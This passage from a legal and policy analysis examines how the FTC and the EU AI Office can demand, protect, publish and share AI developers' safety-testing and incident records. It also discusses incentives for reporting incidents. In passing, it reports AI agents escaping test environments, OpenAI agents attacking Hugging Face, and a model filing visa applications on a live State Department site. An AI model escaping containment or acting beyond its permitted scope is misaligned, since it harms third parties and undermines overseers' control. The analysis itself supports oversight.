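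Foreign law may forbid a company to answer. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without official approval. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, cited Chinese law when the European Commission demanded access to employees' email accounts on servers in China. EU judges refused in 2024 and 2025 to suspend the demand. The case arose under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, which suggests that judges will take the same approach to requests outside competition law. These were interim rulings, however, and a Chinese AI developer might still decide that breaking Chinese law is riskier than defying the Commission.

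In that situation the Commission's best leverage is its power to restrict access to the EU market. This leverage is weaker against developers such as DeepSeek that publish their model weights, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer stops offering the model in Europe.

The FTC can ask about an unreleased model that only a company's staff use, but it would have to explain how the model is relevant to the study. The AI Office has to overcome the research exemption first. If the Act imposes no duty regarding a model that never reaches the market, the Office will struggle to show that information about it is "necessary" for assessing compliance. A question about a test environment is easier to justify if the developer also used that environment for a released model, because an escape by the unreleased model is then evidence of how well the released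 model's tests were contained.

### Two drafts compared

Suppose officials are choosing between a broad request to a developer for "all documents concerning safety" and a narrow one for the final test reports and release approvals for three named models that the developer released in the past twelve months.

| Legal test | Broad draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Within the regulator's authority | Only in part; "safety" includes fire drills and staff injuries | Yes for the FTC; yes for the AI Office if the models are on the EU market |
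| Definite enough to answer | No | Mostly, once "final" has a definition |
| Relevant or necessary | Impossible to judge without a stated purpose | Yes, if the letter names the practice or duty under review |
| Reasonable burden | A search of nearly every team's files | Probably a few dozen documents |
| Private and privileged material | A great deal | Little, apart from legal advice in an approval |

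The broad draft fails in both systems. Its most obvious defect in the United States is that "safety" has no clear boundary. Thousands of employees at an AI company may discuss safety every day, so the developer could also show that complying would be a serious burden. An American judge might narrow the demand instead of rejecting it, especially if the FTC had offered to limit it to certain teams. In the EU, the demand would probably fail because it has no stated purpose. Adding "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would hardly help, because the Act contains many duties and the regulator would still not have specified which one is at issue.

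The narrow draft would probably survive a legal challenge, but a developer could comply fully and still leave officials with incomplete information. The word "final" excludes drafts, abandoned tests and an evaluator's early warning. A company that approves releases in meetings without minutes may have no approval to hand over. Officials must also know a model's name before they can ask about it, and a request limited to released models omits those that only staff use. An objection raised in a chat channel would not appear in either type of document.

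Officials can close some of these gaps without returning to the broad draft. They can ask for a list of all tests of the three models, including unfinished ones, and for the names of everyone who took part in each decision. They can require the company to state in writing if a document doesn't exist. Once they have the names and dates, they can ask for those people's messages about the model in the two weeks before release. A judge would find the request for messages easier to accept because officials could use the earlier answers to show why they need them.

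Both drafts leave room for dispute. The twelve months could refer to when tests were run or when models were released, so a thirteen-month-old report on a model released within the period might fall outside the request unless officials specify which date counts. In the EU, a developer might also hand over its report on the released version but omit an escape by an earlier prototype, arguing that work on the prototype was exempt research.

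## Confidentiality, security and publication

Even when officials have clear legal power to demand information, they still have to store it and decide who can read it. An inquiry into AI testing collects documents from competing companies, and some of these documents would help a hacker. A leak could do damage, but if officials keep everything secret, no one outside the inquiry can learn from it or check its findings.

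### Sorting the material

| Material | Harm if it leaked | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates, evaluators' working days, approvers' job titles | Mostly embarrassment | Publish, by company where the law allows |
| Training methods, costs and contract prices | Rivals could copy a method or undercut a supplier | Share only with authorities that can protect it; publish in combined form |
| Unrepaired faults in safeguards or test environments | Attackers could use them | Share with agencies that have to act; publish after the repair |
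| Results on dangerous capabilities | Little from a score, a lot from a working attack or laboratory protocol | Publish the score; inspect the transcripts on site |
| Staff names, private messages, users' conversations | Harassment and loss of privacy | Remove before sharing, unless the person's identity is evidence |
| Model weights | Theft of the whole model | Inspect on site only |

A single document can contain several kinds of material. For example, a report on a hacking test may give the date, the score, an engineer's name and the code used to break into the target. Officials can ask the developer to supply these as separate files, so that they can share the date or the score without sharing the code.

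Collecting material from many companies also creates a security risk, because a list of the unrepaired faults in ten developers' test environments would be more useful to an attacker than any one developer's list. Officials can reduce the risk by reading such documents at the developer's office and noting only how serious each fault is and when the developer repaired it. Because the developer then keeps the only copy and could alter it, officials can also record a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

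Outside experts need the same precautions. The European Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them to evaluate a model, and it can end the appointment if those arrangements later prove inadequate.

### Secrecy at the FTC

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, however it obtained them. Section 21, codified in the U.S. Code at *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2*, adds further protections, which differ between studies and investigations.

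| | 6(b) study | Investigation with compulsory demands |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the added protection | The company marks the material confidential | The FTC obtains it while looking for violations |
| Requests from the public | The FTC can refuse if the content falls under an exemption | The FTC can refuse whatever the content |
| If the FTC wants to publish a marked document | At least ten days' notice, and the company can sue | The FTC generally needs the company's consent |
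| After the case | No right in section 21 to get documents back | The company can ask for their return |

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its seventh covers law-enforcement records in certain cases, such as when their release could interfere with enforcement, according to a *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court. The FTC says in its guidance for companies that the third exemption, which covers information protected by another statute, also applies to material under section 6(f).

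An FTC study is less threatening to a company than an investigation, but it offers weaker secrecy. Suppose a journalist asks the FTC for a memo in which an engineer objected to a release. If the agency got the memo through an investigative demand, it can refuse without considering what the memo contains. If the memo came from a study, the agency has to decide whether it is confidential commercial information. The company has a good argument that it is, because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that "confidential" can cover business information that a company customarily keeps private. But the argument could fail if the memo concerns staff relations more than business.

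Neither kind of protection keeps documents from Congress. The FTC must tell the company immediately if Congress asks for information that the company has marked confidential, but section 21 gives the company no right to stop the transfer. A committee could therefore obtain and publish the files that OpenAI and Anthropic have handed over. The FTC can also use relevant documents in court, where the company may ask the judge for a protective order.

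### Who can read the Commission's file

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. The article protects trade secrets, source code, public security and the purpose of investigations. Authorities must ask only for data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete could hinder a yearly inquiry, so officials would have to explain why they still need last year's transcripts. EU law also gives the public a right to request Commission documents, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

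Once the European Commission accuses a developer in preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file under Article 8 of the Commission's implementing regulation. Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of inadequate external testing and cites rival B's contract with an evaluator as a comparison. A gets the contract with B's business secrets blacked out. The full contract and the rest of the file normally go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom A has named to the Commission in advance. They must not tell A what the blacked-out passages contain, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises.

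These advisers have one week to ask for a version of a further document that A itself may read. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases. It can also withhold a document from the advisers if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need to use the document in its defence. Details of an unrepaired security fault would be an obvious candidate.

The regulation bars A's current employees from acting as advisers. It allows advisers to join A or one of its competitors later, but anyone who does so up to three years after the investigation ends must notify the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the documents. These requirements are a weak safeguard in a small field, because an expert without the documents will still remember how B isolates its test environment.

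Article 9 covers disputes over what is confidential. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, so a developer that marks every page "secret" without giving reasons could lose protection for all of it. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but no sooner than a week after notifying the company. To stop the disclosure, the company would have to ask an EU judge for an urgent suspension, whereas in an FTC study, asking a court for a stay blocks disclosure until the court rules.

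Article 9 applies to information the Commission obtained for proceedings it has opened. The answers to the general questions of August 2026 came earlier, so Article 78 protects them for now. If officials later put those answers in a case file, the accused company's outside advisers could probably read them. Developers may therefore write cautiously even when nobody suspects them of anything.

### Publishing findings about a few companies

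Publishing the average of confidential figures isn't safe when the group is small, for example when four developers tell a regulator how many working days their external evaluators had.

| Developer | Working days | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | No |
| B | 12 | Yes, in its system card |
| C | 5 | No |
| D | 3 | No |

The regulator publishes only the average for the four developers, 10 days. Developer A multiplies this by four and subtracts its own 20 days, which leaves 20 for the other three. It then subtracts B's 12 and finds that C and D had 8 days between them. If the regulator also publishes the lowest figure, 3, to show the spread, A can conclude that one of them had 3 days and the other 5.

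A second report can reveal more. If a fifth developer joins the next year and the average rises from 10 to 11, the total rises from 40 to 55. If the first four developers' figures haven't changed, the newcomer's must be 15. Counts can also reveal individual answers. If a regulator reports that three of four developers test models before internal use, the one that doesn't can infer that the other three do.

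A range such as "from a few days to about four weeks" protects the companies better, but it doesn't show that half of them gave their evaluators a week or less. Regulators can also describe practices without naming companies. They should then present each practice separately, because readers who know that the company with the shortest tests also had the most waivers may soon guess which one it is.

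Delaying publication works well for security faults, since describing a fault does less harm once every affected developer has fixed it. Officials should set the publication date in advance, or a developer could postpone the report by postponing the repair. For embarrassing facts, delay mainly makes the findings less useful. The regulator could instead put each company's figures in a restricted annex for legislators and other authorities. They could then check the public version against the annex, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

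The FTC has faced this problem before. In the 1970s it made large conglomerates report their finances separately for each line of business and planned to publish only combined figures, according to a law-review note, *The FTC's Annual Line-of-Business Reporting Program*. Congress still worried about exposure, so in 1980 it prohibited FTC staff from disclosing the data in a form that identified the company, as Counsel Stack notes, and restricted its use to statistical purposes.

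No such blanket ban applies to an ordinary 6(b) study. The FTC may name companies when it publishes facts that sections 6(f) and 21 don't protect, and it can ask for their consent to publish the rest. Developer A would probably be happy for the FTC to publish its 20 days, and if B agreed too, readers would wonder why C and D had not.

### Sharing between regulators

Developers face overlapping demands. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent both companies further questions three weeks later.

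The FTC may share confidential material with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It can also share material with foreign agencies, but on stricter terms. The foreign agency must show a legal basis for keeping the material secret, and the case must usually concern fraud, deception or a practice "substantially similar" to one prohibited by the laws the FTC administers. The FTC cannot share material from competition cases with foreign agencies under these terms.

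Congress created the foreign power in 2006 with online fraud in mind. A U.S. Senate report cited FTC figures showing that cross-border cases had risen from 11% of consumer complaints in 2000 to 16% in 2004. Investigating a false claim about external testing fits that purpose well. Investigating a failure to assess systemic risk under Article 55 of the AI Act fits less well, because no law that the FTC enforces contains a similar duty. The power also expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends it, according to notes in Counsel Stack's *Confidentiality*.

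Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement guarantees adequate secrecy. The Commission does not appear to have announced such an arrangement with the FTC. Any arrangement would have to address access to the file, because the FTC would want an assurance that the accused company's advisers could not read what it had sent. The implementing regulation excludes confidential information belonging to "other competent authorities" from that access, but it is unclear whether a foreign agency counts as one.

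Companies can remove much of the difficulty by waiving confidentiality, as they often do in international merger cases so that authorities can discuss the evidence. An AI developer under investigation on both continents has less reason to agree, since each authority could use the other's evidence against it.

Without sharing between regulators, a developer repeats work. Suppose it takes 100 working days to find and check the records for a set of questions, and 30 more to put the answers in the form that one regulator wants. If three regulators asked entirely different questions, the developer would need 390 days. If they used the same definitions and period, the developer could search once and need only 190. These numbers are invented, but the search that the developer avoids repeating is usually the larger part of the work.

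Different questions can also produce answers that seem to contradict each other. A developer might truthfully report two incidents to the AI Office, which asked about Europe, and nine to the FTC. Regulators can prevent this by exchanging blank questionnaires before sending them, which reveals no company secrets. Separate requests can still help regulators detect a developer that changes its story, because it may give them different answers to the same question.

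### Does compulsion punish candour?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents first. The FTC is now investigating both, and the European Commission plans formal proceedings against them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A developer that has said nothing could conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

If developers did draw that conclusion, regulators would lose the reports and also knowledge of any incidents those reports would have led other companies to discover. Brinsa (2026) points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that Anthropic discovered its three cases only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts.

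The events of 2026 only partly support the objection. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, and neither is known to have received comparable demands, so disclosure alone doesn't explain which companies the authorities chose to target. The FTC had reportedly opened its investigation before the Hugging Face attack. Some of the disclosures were also not fully voluntary. Companies often revealed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

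The simplest remedy is to ask every developer the same questions about incidents. ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists other companies had also had incidents, but the AI Office is known to have sent its detailed incident questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sending them to all the developers in the safety round would make the two that spoke first look less like targets, and might reveal incidents that the others had kept quiet.

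Concealing an incident must also cost a developer more, on average, than reporting it. Suppose reporting costs €10 million in lawyers, repairs and fines, and officials discover one in five concealed incidents. The penalty for concealment must then exceed €50 million. If officials discover only one in twenty, it must exceed €200 million. The AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover is high enough for a large developer, but the Commission would have to be willing to impose fines of that size. Heavy penalties can discourage a company from looking for incidents, unless the law requires it to monitor its models.

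As well as threatening penalties, a regulator can promise not to use a voluntary report to punish the company that files it. Aviation has the longest experience with such promises. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

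The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot filed a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they are protected, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. Pilots also report as individuals, while an AI company's lawyers would review each report first.

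The FAA's programme for airlines is a closer comparison. An airline that promptly reports a violation, stops it and corrects the cause can usually avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections on dozens of aircraft, then kept flying them for several days. An FAA supervisor went along with this. After a public scandal, the airline agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. An AI regulator should therefore protect developers that report a problem only if they also fix it.

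A voluntary reporting scheme should also protect the report but not the underlying facts. Otherwise a developer could make its worst logs unusable as evidence by handing them over a day before the regulator's letter arrived. A body that can't fine anyone, such as the UK's AISI, could receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation safety. Current law gives AI developers much less protection. The FTC keeps voluntary documents as confidential as compelled ones if the company supplies them in place of a demand and marks them confidential, but it can still use them in a case. Under Article 9 of the EU's implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that an accused company may get access to them under the rules on access to the file.

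The White House has tried both threats and incentives. In October, Anthropic told the government that during tests a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Super Intelligence Force then told developers to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it specified no penalty (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*).

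By November the same group was urging agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for twelve months. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes this as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. On Geller's account, the relief would benefit Hugging Face, as the victim of OpenAI's agents, but give OpenAI no additional reason to report.
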